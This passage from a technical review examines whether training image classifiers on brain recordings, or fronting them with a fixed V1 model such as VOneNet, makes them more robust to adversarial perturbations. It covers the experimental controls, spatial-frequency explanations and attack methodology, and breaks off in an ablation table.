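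Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from IT in six macaques through implanted electrodes. They trained on data from three of the animals and tested on data from the other three. This tests similarity more strictly than the V1 experiments did, because a network can't do well by matching the quirks of the animals it was trained on.

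They started with CORnet-S, a compact network with recurrent connections and four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. It had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures. They then adjusted all its weights with a classification loss and a second loss that pulled the "IT" block towards the recordings. This second loss used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between pictures. In its usual linear form, it is

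$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

K_ij is the dot product of the network's responses to pictures i and j, after subtracting each unit's mean, and L_ij is the same for the recorded neurons. CKA is 1 if K and L are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It depends only on the overall pattern, so doubling all the network's responses doesn't change it.

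Dapello and colleagues trained 30 networks, using six weights on the IT loss and five random seeds for each weight. Networks that resembled IT more closely were more robust, with a correlation above 0.8, and their errors on individual pictures were more like people's. A heavier IT loss could raise both IT similarity and robustness without one causing the other, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the content of the IT data matters. They therefore included control networks trained on random targets and on IT responses paired with the wrong pictures. They also used an adversarially trained network as a reference.

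The attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 1/1020, a quarter of one grey level. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 32 times as large. If the original pixel values are whole grey levels, saving an attacked picture in an ordinary image file would round every pixel back to its original value.

There is a reasonable case for such a small budget, because small shifts add up over the larger number of inputs in a bigger picture. Ordinary networks for ImageNet-sized pictures can therefore fail at very small perturbations, and a larger budget might have reduced the accuracy of all of them to zero. A test at 1/1020 can show which of several fragile networks is the least fragile, but it gives very little evidence of how they would do at 1/255, and even less at 8/255. It also can't show how far the IT-aligned networks fall short of adversarial training, because a network trained to withstand much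 larger perturbations should lose almost no accuracy at a quarter of a grey level.

The improvements in robustness and in similarity to human behaviour carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object that were missing from the IT training set. The benefit of the mouse regulariser carried over from ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, whereas the IT target seems to act more like extra training on particular objects. If so, a generally robust network would need recordings for a very wide range of objects, and Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

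The case for using IT data also depends on IT being robust. In later experiments, individual IT neurons were more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than this reasoning implies (see the section on how robust brains are).

### Human brain scans as a target

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into healthy people, so most human experiments record signals from outside the head. EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, tracks that activity quickly but locates it imprecisely. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used EEG targets and found the gains its title describes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity slowly but show its location much more precisely. Researchers can therefore use fMRI to compare targets from different areas of the same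 brain, which the other experiments could not do.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The main analysis uses one participant, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. For each photograph and brain area, the target is a list of activation levels, one for each voxel (a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres wide). Shao and colleagues averaged the responses to repeated photographs and compressed the lists to remove noise.

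The seven areas lie along or near the ventral visual stream, the pathway associated with object recognition. V1 and V2 process local detail, and V4 is an intermediate stage. VO responds preferentially to objects, PHC to scenes and LO to whole shapes. TO overlaps with an area better known for responding to motion, though researchers have also linked it to the perception of three-dimensional shape.

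Classification training needs far more pictures than anyone has seen in a scanner, so Shao and colleagues trained seven ResNet-18 networks, one per brain area, to predict the area's activity from a photograph. They trained on 8,859 photographs and tested on the remaining 982. All seven networks did much better than versions trained on shuffled data, whose predictions had almost no correlation with the real recordings. Shao and colleagues then froze the networks and used them in place of the brain areas.

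**The second output head.** The network that learns to classify is also a ResNet-18. Its last convolutional block ends in an averaging step that produces a single list of features, z, for each picture x. One output layer, the task head, turns z into class scores. Another, the neural head, turns z into a prediction of the brain area's activity. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f^t(z),\, y\big) + \alpha\, \big\|f^n(z) - g(x)\big\|_2^2$$

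Here f^t is the task head, y is the correct class, f^n is the neural head, and g(x) is the predictor's output for the picture. The weight α balances the two tasks. Shao and colleagues removed the neural head before the attacks, so the brain data could affect the result only through the shared layers.

The neural head is a linear layer, so this is the looser kind of constraint that Li and colleagues had avoided by using similarities.

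The main task used 50 ImageNet classes. Shao and colleagues ran a standard ImageNet classifier on the photographs shown in the scanner and kept the classes it predicted most often, so that the task's images would be similar to those the predictors were trained on.

### The four controls

Shao and colleagues compared the seven guided networks with four others:

- **None** has no neural head and learns only to classify.
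- **Random** has a neural head, but its target comes from a predictor with random, untrained weights.
- **V1-shuffle** uses the trained V1 predictor, but feeds it a different picture from the one the network is classifying.
- **TO-shuffle** does the same with the TO predictor.

The Random control tests whether adding a second output and a second loss is enough to help. In the shuffled controls, the best a network can do is always predict the average response, so these controls have little lasting influence on its features.

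The guided network might benefit from imitating any network trained on natural photographs, so a useful control would have been a predictor trained without brain data, such as one that outputs the features of another image classifier. Li and colleagues ran a control of this kind with VGG features, which helped much less than mouse V1. Pixel similarity would also have been worth testing, at least against the V1 target.

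### Robustness from V1 to TO

The main test was white-box PGD with an L∞ budget, over a range of strengths. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a perturbation of 0.015, or about 3.8 grey levels, causes the None network to classify a llama as a Komodo dragon with 99.63% confidence.

All four controls were about equally vulnerable, and all seven guided networks were more robust than any of them. V1 and V2 gave similar gains, the smallest of the seven. The gains were larger for V4, then LO, then VO and PHC, and largest for TO. Data from three other participants produced a similar ranking.

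The ranking also held under FGSM, two L2 attacks and AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is the most valuable because neither the mouse nor the pixel regulariser has a published AutoAttack score. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free component, which makes it hard to explain the ranking by masked gradients alone. Shao and colleagues also reused the guided networks for image captioning, with newly trained caption generators on top, and found the same ranking under PGD. So the benefit lies in the shared features and can carry over to a new task.

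On CIFAR-100, the ranking stayed the same, but the gains were so much smaller that the plot needs an enlarged inset to separate the curves. Shao and colleagues attribute this to image size. The predictors had learned from 227-by-227-pixel photographs and had to be retrained on shrunken versions to work with 32-by-32 images. Most earlier experiments in this field used 32-by-32 images, so their results are hard to compare with the ImageNet gains.

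### Accuracy relative to clean pictures

Shao and colleagues report accuracy under attack as a share of each network's own accuracy on clean pictures:

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{adv}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}\right|$$

When the attack lowers accuracy, the normalised score is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. A network that classifies 80% of clean pictures and 40% of attacked ones correctly scores 0.50. A second network that classifies 60% and 33% correctly scores 0.55, so it looks more robust even though it gets fewer pictures right in both conditions.

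Shao and colleagues chose this measure because they were interested in improvement rather than absolute accuracy. It suits their question of how the gain changes from one area to the next. But it leaves out any loss of clean accuracy, which was three percentage points with monkey V1, and it makes the results hard to compare with published figures for adversarial training. None of the 16 networks in the paper was adversarially trained.

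### Why TO might come out on top

Shao and colleagues read the ranking as evidence that the brain builds up robustness step by step along the ventral stream. They also point out that TO may rank first because its data were cleaner. TO had the highest noise ceiling of the seven areas, meaning that the largest share of its signal came from the pictures rather than from measurement noise, and its predictor was the most accurate. Cleaner data may work better as training targets, as the modelled responses did in the mouse and monkey V1 experiments. Adding noise to the TO data until its noise ceiling matched V1's would test this explanation.

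The neural head's position in the network may also favour the later areas. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, so its activity depends on where things are in the picture. The neural head receives features that the network has already averaged over all positions, which removes most of that information. The mouse experiments matched V1 to early layers during training. Attaching a V1 target to an early layer of Shao and colleagues' network might therefore give a larger gain, and the rise from V1 to TO could be partly due to where the head attaches.

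### Is it just smoothing?

A network whose loss changes slowly around each picture is usually harder to attack. Shao and colleagues measured the steepest gradient near each picture and found that the guided networks had flatter losses than the controls. Ranking the brain areas by flatness gave almost the same order as ranking them by robustness, except that V2 was slightly worse than V1.

Weight decay can also flatten the loss, without any brain data. Shao and colleagues trained five more ResNet-18 networks with increasing weight decay, chosen to cover about the same range of smoothness as the guided networks. These networks also became more robust to PGD as weight decay increased. Shao and colleagues then compared the two groups on transfer attacks, using PGD perturbations made on the None network, to test whether brain data add anything beyond smoothness.

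The guided networks resisted these perturbations better than weight-decay networks of equal smoothness, and those guided by later areas resisted them best. Shao and colleagues conclude that brain data lead to a different kind of representation, and other measurements support this. The weight-decay networks and most of the controls had very similar tables of distances between pictures, while the guided networks' tables were clearly different.

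That difference is also a reason for caution about the transfer result, since a transfer attack overstates the robustness of any network that relies on different patterns from the substitute. A white-box attack at matched smoothness would be a fairer comparison of robustness.

Shao and colleagues also tested pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. The control networks mostly classified these pictures by texture. Networks guided by later brain areas classified them by shape more often, and weight decay did not have a comparable effect. People rely almost entirely on shape in such tests, so the brain data made the networks more human-like in at least one respect, which smoothing alone did not do.

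### Coarse geometry without the detailed responses

The group revised and retitled the paper in 2025 as *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. The revision examines which part of the brain signal produces the gain. One candidate is the coarse geometry of an area's responses, meaning how tightly the responses to one category of object cluster together and how easily a flat boundary separates them from responses to other categories. Training with this geometry alone, without the detailed response to each picture, reproduced the rise in robustness along the ventral stream.

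If the brain's contribution is tight, well-separated categories, it is easier to describe and may be easier to replace. A loss function could reward that geometry directly, just as thresholded pixel similarity replaced the mouse recordings. Training with such a loss and no brain data would show whether the scans supply anything that is hard to design by hand. The same group has since tested another simple explanation, that brain-guided networks favour particular spatial frequencies.

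## Whether a preference for coarse image detail explains the gains

Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training on recordings from mouse or monkey V1 makes networks more robust partly because it shifts their preference towards low spatial frequencies, or coarse detail. Ordinary networks also rely on fine texture because it helps predict the class, but an attacker can change fine texture without anyone noticing. If this explanation is right, a simple blur could replace the brain recordings.

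Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, had reached a similar idea by comparing networks with recordings from macaque V1. More robust networks matched V1 better, including in the frequencies that their units preferred. They suggest that our visual system withstands tiny changes partly because it doesn't encode high frequencies.

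### The frequencies in adversarial perturbations

An attack limited to small pixel changes should concentrate on the patterns that affect the network most, so the frequencies in a minimal perturbation roughly indicate what the network is sensitive to. Li and colleagues computed the half-power frequency of the minimal L∞ perturbations for 1,000 test pictures, which is the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. Frequency is measured in cycles per pixel, so a wave that repeats every two pixels has a frequency of 0.5.

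The half-power frequency, below which half of a perturbation's power lies, was 0.442 cycles per pixel for perturbations against an ordinary ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 and 0.316 for those against the mouse-regularised one, or about 14 and 10 cycles across a 32-pixel picture. It would be about 0.40 for a perturbation with equal power at every frequency, because a circle of that radius covers half of the square grid of frequencies (π × 0.40² ≈ 0.5). So the perturbations against the ordinary network lean towards fine detail, and those against the regularised network towards coarse detail.

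The half-power frequency is less useful for comparing different kinds of network. The ordinary VGG-19 in the monkey experiments scored 0.316, the same as the mouse-regularised ResNet, but was much easier to fool. Using the monkey data barely changed its score.

### Hybrid images

Hybrid pictures, which Li and colleagues also used on the monkey-regularised network, test frequency preference without an attack. Each hybrid combines one photograph's spatial frequencies up to a chosen mixing frequency with another photograph's frequencies above it. As the mixing frequency rises, the network switches from the second photograph's class to the first's. The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which it is equally likely to choose either class.

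The reversal frequency was 0.528 for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.371 for the mouse-regularised one, or about 8.4 and 5.9 cycles across the picture. A frequency of 1 is the finest detail that the pixel grid can hold along one axis, which is 16 cycles. The regularised network therefore needs less coarse detail before it follows the coarse picture.

The reported spread of these figures, less than 0.001, comes from re-pairing the photographs and does not include variation from retraining the networks. That variation is probably small compared with the gap of 0.157, because five blurred networks that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.006 on this test.

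### Where the preference comes from

Li and colleagues split the table of mouse neural similarities into its main components and approximated each one by a weighted sum of the image's pixels. The strongest components corresponded to coarse patterns of light and dark, so a network that copies the table learns mainly coarse distinctions.

The difference between the two species fits this account. Neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and those in monkey V1 about 2.43. The pictures were about 67.5 degrees high for the mice and 6.7 degrees for the monkeys, so the preferred frequencies were about 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per picture. Monkey V1 would therefore push a network towards much finer detail. Li and colleagues speculate that the monkey data also contain robust features unrelated to low frequencies.

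Pixel similarity is inherently biased towards coarse detail. The dot product of two pictures equals the sum, over all frequencies, of the products of their Fourier coefficients. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so each doubling of frequency carries about the same share of the variance. In a 32-pixel picture, the frequencies below four cycles per picture hold about half of the variance but make up only about 5% of the Fourier components. Two photographs therefore have a high pixel similarity mostly because their coarse layouts are similar.

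Attias and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on their pixel-regularised networks for 10,000 steps and computed the spectrum of the resulting perturbations. These had relatively more low-frequency power than perturbations against the unregularised network, whether the images for the similarity loss came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The pixel regulariser's large gains on fine-grained noise are also consistent with a preference for coarse detail, and Li and colleagues had found the same pattern with the brain data. The Boundary Attack moves in random directions, so an unfinished run leaves noise at all frequencies and could obscure the difference between the networks.

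### Blurring and PCA without any brain data

To test the hypothesis directly, Li and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network on colour CIFAR-10. One version blurred each picture with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation (σ) was 1.5 pixels. The other used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the patterns along which the training pictures vary most, and kept only the strongest 512 of 3,072. Natural pictures vary most at low frequencies, so this also removes mainly fine detail.

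They attacked these networks and 15 others, most of them from RobustBench, with targeted PGD and a targeted, gradient-based boundary attack, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each picture:

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Mean minimal L∞ perturbation (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary networks | 93.8–95.0% | 1.03–1.75 |
| Blur in front of a ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 2.30 |
| PCA in front of a ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 2.69 |
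| Two networks trained for common corruptions | 94.8% and 95.8% | 3.53 and 1.52 |
| Seven adversarially trained networks | 88.3–92.2% | 15.33–18.45 |

Blurring raised the minimal perturbation to between 1.3 and 2.2 times that of the ordinary networks. On ImageNet, a blur 3 pixels wide raised it from 0.45 to 2.11 grey levels and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 71.9%. But the adversarially trained ImageNet networks reached more than 10 grey levels.

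Li and colleagues describe their filtered networks as comparable in robustness to more sophisticated methods. This is fair for common corruptions on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with blurs between 1 and 3 pixels wide and plotted accuracy on corrupted pictures against reversal frequency. Most of the other networks, apart from those trained for corruptions, lay close to this curve. Accuracy was highest at a moderate blur, and on ImageNet the other networks were further from the curve. The comparison does not hold for adversarial perturbations, because the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks withstood changes about seven times as large as the blurred network did.

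The blurred network also fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to. Its half-power frequency was 0.181, against 0.316 for the mouse-regularised network, so it had the stronger preference for coarse detail. But it was less robust, with a minimal perturbation of 2.30 grey levels against 3.09. One network took colour images and the other grey, so this is only a hint that a stronger preference for coarse detail doesn't bring more robustness.

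### An attacker who knows about the blur

The attacks in the table passed gradients through the filter, so the figures already describe an attacker who knows about it. A Gaussian blur multiplies a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels keeps about 6% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels and about 90% of one that repeats every 20 pixels. It leaves a uniform change in brightness unaltered. An attacker can therefore still succeed with coarse changes, but these are harder to exploit, which probably explains why the minimal perturbation grows. The mean minimal perturbation is 2.30 grey levels, so at most 29% of pictures can have one of 8 or more, and the true share is probably much smaller.

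*BlurNet* (2019) tests defences that filter a network's feature maps. They worked against an attack that changes only the object in the picture. However, ten steps of PGD, allowed to change any pixel by up to 8/255, broke all of them.

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on low-pass pictures, which keep only the frequencies below a cutoff, and tested whether perturbations transferred between these networks and an ordinary one. The more detail the filter removed, the less often perturbations transferred in either direction, so an attacker who doesn't know about the filter does worse. Some of the pixel regulariser's gain against transferred FGSM could arise this way, because the regularised and ordinary networks rely on different frequencies.

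### Networks that use coarse detail and are still fragile

Training on low-pass filtered images produces a preference for coarse detail but almost no robustness at the standard perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 and on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their low-pass networks correctly classified 67.9% of clean CIFAR-100 images and 55.8% of clean Tiny ImageNet images, but PGD attacks reduced both figures to zero. Adversarially trained networks kept 27.8% and 23.3% accuracy under the same attacks.

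These results are compatible with the gains from blurring. Li and colleagues measured how large a perturbation must be to fool the network, and an increase from one or two grey levels to 2.3 does not show up in a test at 8. But the results rule out the strong form of the hypothesis, that a preference for low frequencies is enough to make a network robust.

The effect also depends on the pictures. Bernhard and colleagues added a loss that penalises differences between a network's outputs for a picture x and for its low-pass copy:

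$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \|f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2$$

Under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels, this gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 but up to 41% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The information that identifies a house number lies mostly in low frequencies, whereas the useful information in CIFAR-10 is spread across all frequencies. An ordinary SVHN network was also already insensitive to very fine noise. Most experiments with brain data use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classes, so nobody knows whether the gains from brain data would be larger on images like those in SVHN.

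*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently, using the ratio of each network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images to its accuracy on clean images. Across all the networks, those with a higher ratio were more robust to PGD attacks, but among the adversarially trained ones, robustness rose and then fell as the ratio increased. The best adversarial robustness occurred only in networks that could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone. So ignoring fine detail may be necessary but not sufficient for high robustness, at least in this architecture.

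### The "human channel"

People don't rely mainly on the lowest frequencies either. Subramanian and colleagues added noise to grey photographs shown at a fifth of their normal contrast. People were most sensitive to noise between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and noise outside that octave made little difference. This band, the "human channel", is in the middle of the range for a 224-pixel picture, which can hold up to 112 cycles.

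That suggested the gain from blurring might not come from the lowest frequencies. A Gaussian blur removes detail gradually, so it can leave part of the human channel intact, and that part might produce the gain. Subramanian and colleagues found mixed evidence, though. Among their adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in robustness, but the more robust networks had wider, less human-like bands.

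Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that the measurement was part of the problem, because adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. They divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on noise-free low-contrast pictures and used all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16 broad ones. The adversarially trained networks then had the narrowest bands, the reverse of the earlier finding, although the paper's closing summary states the opposite. The band's centre was unrelated to any of their benchmarks. A theory that depends on the band's width is hard to test while the two methods give conflicting results about which networks have narrow bands.

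### Imposing each band by training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both explanations on the seven networks guided by areas of the human visual stream and their four controls. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and measured the share of power in six frequency bands. They then correlated the change in each share, relative to the ordinary network, with the gain in robustness:

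| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

Networks guided by later brain areas relied more on the lowest frequencies and the human channel, and less on the finest detail. The profiles were similar under an L2 attack, FGSM, and two L∞ budgets other than 4/255. But the correlations are based on ten networks, and the shares in the six frequency bands add up to 100%, so a rise in one band means a fall in at least one other. Because six bands were tested, the result for 7–14 cycles would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

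A correlation of 0.98 looks like strong support for the human channel, so Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks to rely on it, with no brain data. Each wave in a picture has a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Phase scrambling randomises the phases and keeps the strengths, which destroys edges and shapes without changing how much power the picture has at each frequency. They scrambled only the waves outside a chosen band:

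$$\phi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

Here φ is the original phase, φ_r a random one, and ∠ takes the angle of the result. The mask M is 1 for frequencies to keep and 0 for frequencies to scramble, with a gradual transition between them. The scrambled waves stay in the picture as misleading noise, so training encourages the network to ignore them. Shao and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pictures with scrambled versions for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five networks per condition and tested them on normal pictures attacked with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

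| Band left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lowest with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Equal or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one blur width | Equal or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, mixed blur widths | Equal or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

The training worked, since it shifted perturbations against the new networks towards the chosen band. Making a network rely on the human channel therefore reduced its robustness, even though the most robust guided networks relied on it most. In the reverse test, Shao and colleagues scrambled only one band. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness less than scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, so the human channel isn't especially necessary either.

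### How much the low frequencies contribute

For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks from pretrained weights, as they had done for the guided networks. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks, but was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with mixed blur widths shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by LO, the brain area that responds to whole shapes. The LO-guided network had barely shifted. Shao and colleagues conclude that low frequencies make a limited contribution to robustness and that the shift is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

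Their case against the human channel is strong, because they changed the band directly and robustness fell. The case against low frequencies is weaker, because it relies on the assumption that a larger shift should bring a larger gain. The results of Li and colleagues and of Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a preference for coarse detail can be too strong, so a small shift in the right frequencies might help more than a large one.

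Training with mixed blur widths and no brain data matched guidance by LO, which is a better result than "modest" suggests. In the group's earlier ranking, LO guidance gave more robustness than guidance by V1, V2 or V4. If that order holds here, the blur training did at least as well as guidance by any of those three areas. It fell short of guidance by TO, which gave the largest gain of the seven areas.

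One blur condition was also a weaker test than it appears, because it left much more fine detail intact than the original filter. Shao and colleagues used a blur width of 1.5 pixels because Li and colleagues had chosen it for 32-pixel images. It halves the strength of waves at about 4 cycles per image there, but at about 28 cycles per image in the 224-pixel images of the new experiment.

Unlike Li and colleagues, who built a filter into the network, Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures. They caution that a built-in filter also alters the gradients used for training and attacks, which makes its benefit hard to interpret. A fixed blur is differentiable, so its gradients are accurate, but the attack receives only very weak gradients for fine detail.

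The experiments also do not fully explain the gains of the V1-regularised networks. The mouse and pixel targets act on early layers, and the mouse network's half-power frequency fell by more than a quarter. The guided networks receive their brain data at the last layer before the output, and their half-power frequency shifts much less. Low frequencies could therefore matter more for the mouse and pixel regularisers than for the networks that Shao and colleagues tested. This could be tested by training an unregularised network to the same half-power frequency as the mouse-regularised one and attacking both in the same way.

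Frequency training also did little to make networks more brain-like. Shao and colleagues compared the distances between 1,000 pictures in each network with the corresponding distances in V1, V4 and TO. Most frequency-trained networks were about as similar to the brain as the ordinary network. The strong version of the mixed-blur training made the network slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but still much less similar than the guided networks.

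### Blurring and human errors

Low-pass filtering does make networks behave more like people in another respect. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures and left the networks unchanged. Their main network was a large vision transformer trained on pictures and their captions. They measured error consistency, which asks whether a network and a person get the same pictures right and wrong more often than chance would predict:

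$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

A blur 2.5 pixels wide raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Two observers who are each right on 72% of pictures would agree on about 60% by chance, so a κ of 0.37 means they agree on about 75% and a κ of 0.43 means about 77%. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as for people. Accuracy on distorted pictures fell from 78% to 72%, which is also the human level.

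Wolff and colleagues then searched for the filter that would give the highest error consistency, and it too kept mainly low frequencies. They attribute the effect to the pictures being shown to people for only 200 milliseconds. At such short exposures, the eye and the early visual system pass on little fine detail, so a blurred picture is closer to the information people had.

A preference for coarse image detail may explain some of the human-like behaviour of brain-guided networks, such as their preference for shape. But Wolff and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their results are not evidence of adversarial robustness. A network can also prefer shape without relying more on low frequencies. In the comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper, a network trained on pictures with altered textures chose shape in 81% of conflicts between shape and texture, yet kept a smaller share of its accuracy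 on low-pass filtered pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50 did.

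## Networks built with properties of visual cortex

If a network trained to match brain recordings becomes more robust, it is hard to tell which property of the recordings is responsible. Researchers can instead build a known property of visual cortex into the network or its training loss, then remove it and measure the effect. The best-known example is VOneNet, which puts a fixed model of primate V1 in front of an ordinary network.

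In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 ImageNet networks. They measured how well each network's activity predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images, and its accuracy under PGD attacks with very small perturbations. Networks that predicted V1 better were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the others, and the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

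### A model of V1 as the first layer

VOneNet replaces the first block of a standard network with the VOneBlock, whose filters never change during training. The rest of the network learns to classify ImageNet pictures in the usual way, without adversarial examples.

The first stage of the VOneBlock is a bank of 512 Gabor filters, a classic description of what V1 neurons respond to. Each filter is a patch of stripes that fades out away from its centre:

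$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

Here x′ and y′ are pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ_x and σ_y set the size and shape of the patch. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from published measurements of primate V1 neurons. The highest frequency allowed is 5.6 cycles per degree of visual angle, or about 45 cycles across a 224-pixel image. An image of that width can hold up to 112 cycles, so no filter is centred on the finest detail.

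In the second stage, half of the filters feed simple cells, which pass on positive outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells. Each complex cell combines the outputs a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, giving a response of √((a² + b²)/2). If the outputs are 3 and 4, the response is about 3.5. Shifting the stripes in the picture by a quarter of a cycle changes the outputs to 4 and −3, but the response stays the same. A complex cell therefore responds to stripes regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall.

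The third stage adds noise to imitate V1 neurons, whose spike counts vary from trial to trial with a variance roughly equal to their mean. The VOneBlock scales its activity so that the average matches that of V1 neurons in a 25-millisecond window, 0.324 spikes, and then adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to each unit's activity. For a unit with average activity, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324 ≈ 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on after training, so the network can give different outputs for the same image.

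### Why random responses can mislead an attack

A stochastic network draws new noise on each pass, and its gradient depends on that draw. In this form of gradient masking, a PGD step that works for one draw may not work for the next, so the attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network most of the time.

An attacker really wants a perturbation that raises the average loss over all possible draws z. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the remedy is to compute the gradient for k separate draws at every step and follow the mean:

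$$\bar g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(x^t, z_i),\, y\big)$$

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and noise gives each draw a standard deviation of 2. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 31% of the time, which matters because an L∞ attack uses only the sign. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, and the sign is then wrong about 6% of the time.

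Averaging gradients over noise draws works only if each draw has a usable gradient. Real spike counts are whole numbers, so a layer that generated them would block the gradient. The VOneBlock uses Gaussian noise partly for this reason. It computes a unit's noisy response as R + √R·z, where R is the unit's activity and z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attack holds z fixed while it calculates the gradient.

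Dapello and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over ten draws of the model's noise at each step. With an L∞ budget of 1/255, this lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so ordinary PGD had overstated its robustness. In a further search on 500 pictures, a better step size and 128 draws lowered the accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by only about another half a percentage point, so the attack's results had nearly stopped changing. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.8%.

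### The gains of 18% and 3%

The main benchmark combined adversarial attacks with common corruptions. The white-box score was average accuracy under six 64-step PGD attacks, with L∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, and L1 budgets of 40 and 160. The corruption score was average accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark of common corruptions, and the combined score was the mean of the two. The two competing models were ResNet-50s, one adversarially trained at 4/255 and the other trained on pictures with altered textures and deliberately confusing noise.

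| ResNet-50 version | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Combined | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 62.4% |
| Trained on noise and altered textures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 74.1% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 71.7% |

The headline gains of 18% over the base network and 3% over the best rival are differences in percentage points on the combined score. Almost all of the 18 points come from higher accuracy under attack, since accuracy on corruptions rose by only 1.2 points. VOneNet is not the best on either test, but it has the highest combined score because each rival does badly on one of the two. The V1 front end also made CORnet-S and AlexNet more robust to the attacks.

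The choice of budgets favours VOneNet, because the largest L∞ budget tested was a quarter of the one used to train the adversarially trained comparison model. VOneNet matches the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 under perturbations roughly four times as large, but its accuracy is close to chance at 4/255.

### Which parts of the V1 model matter

Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneNet:

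| Change | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
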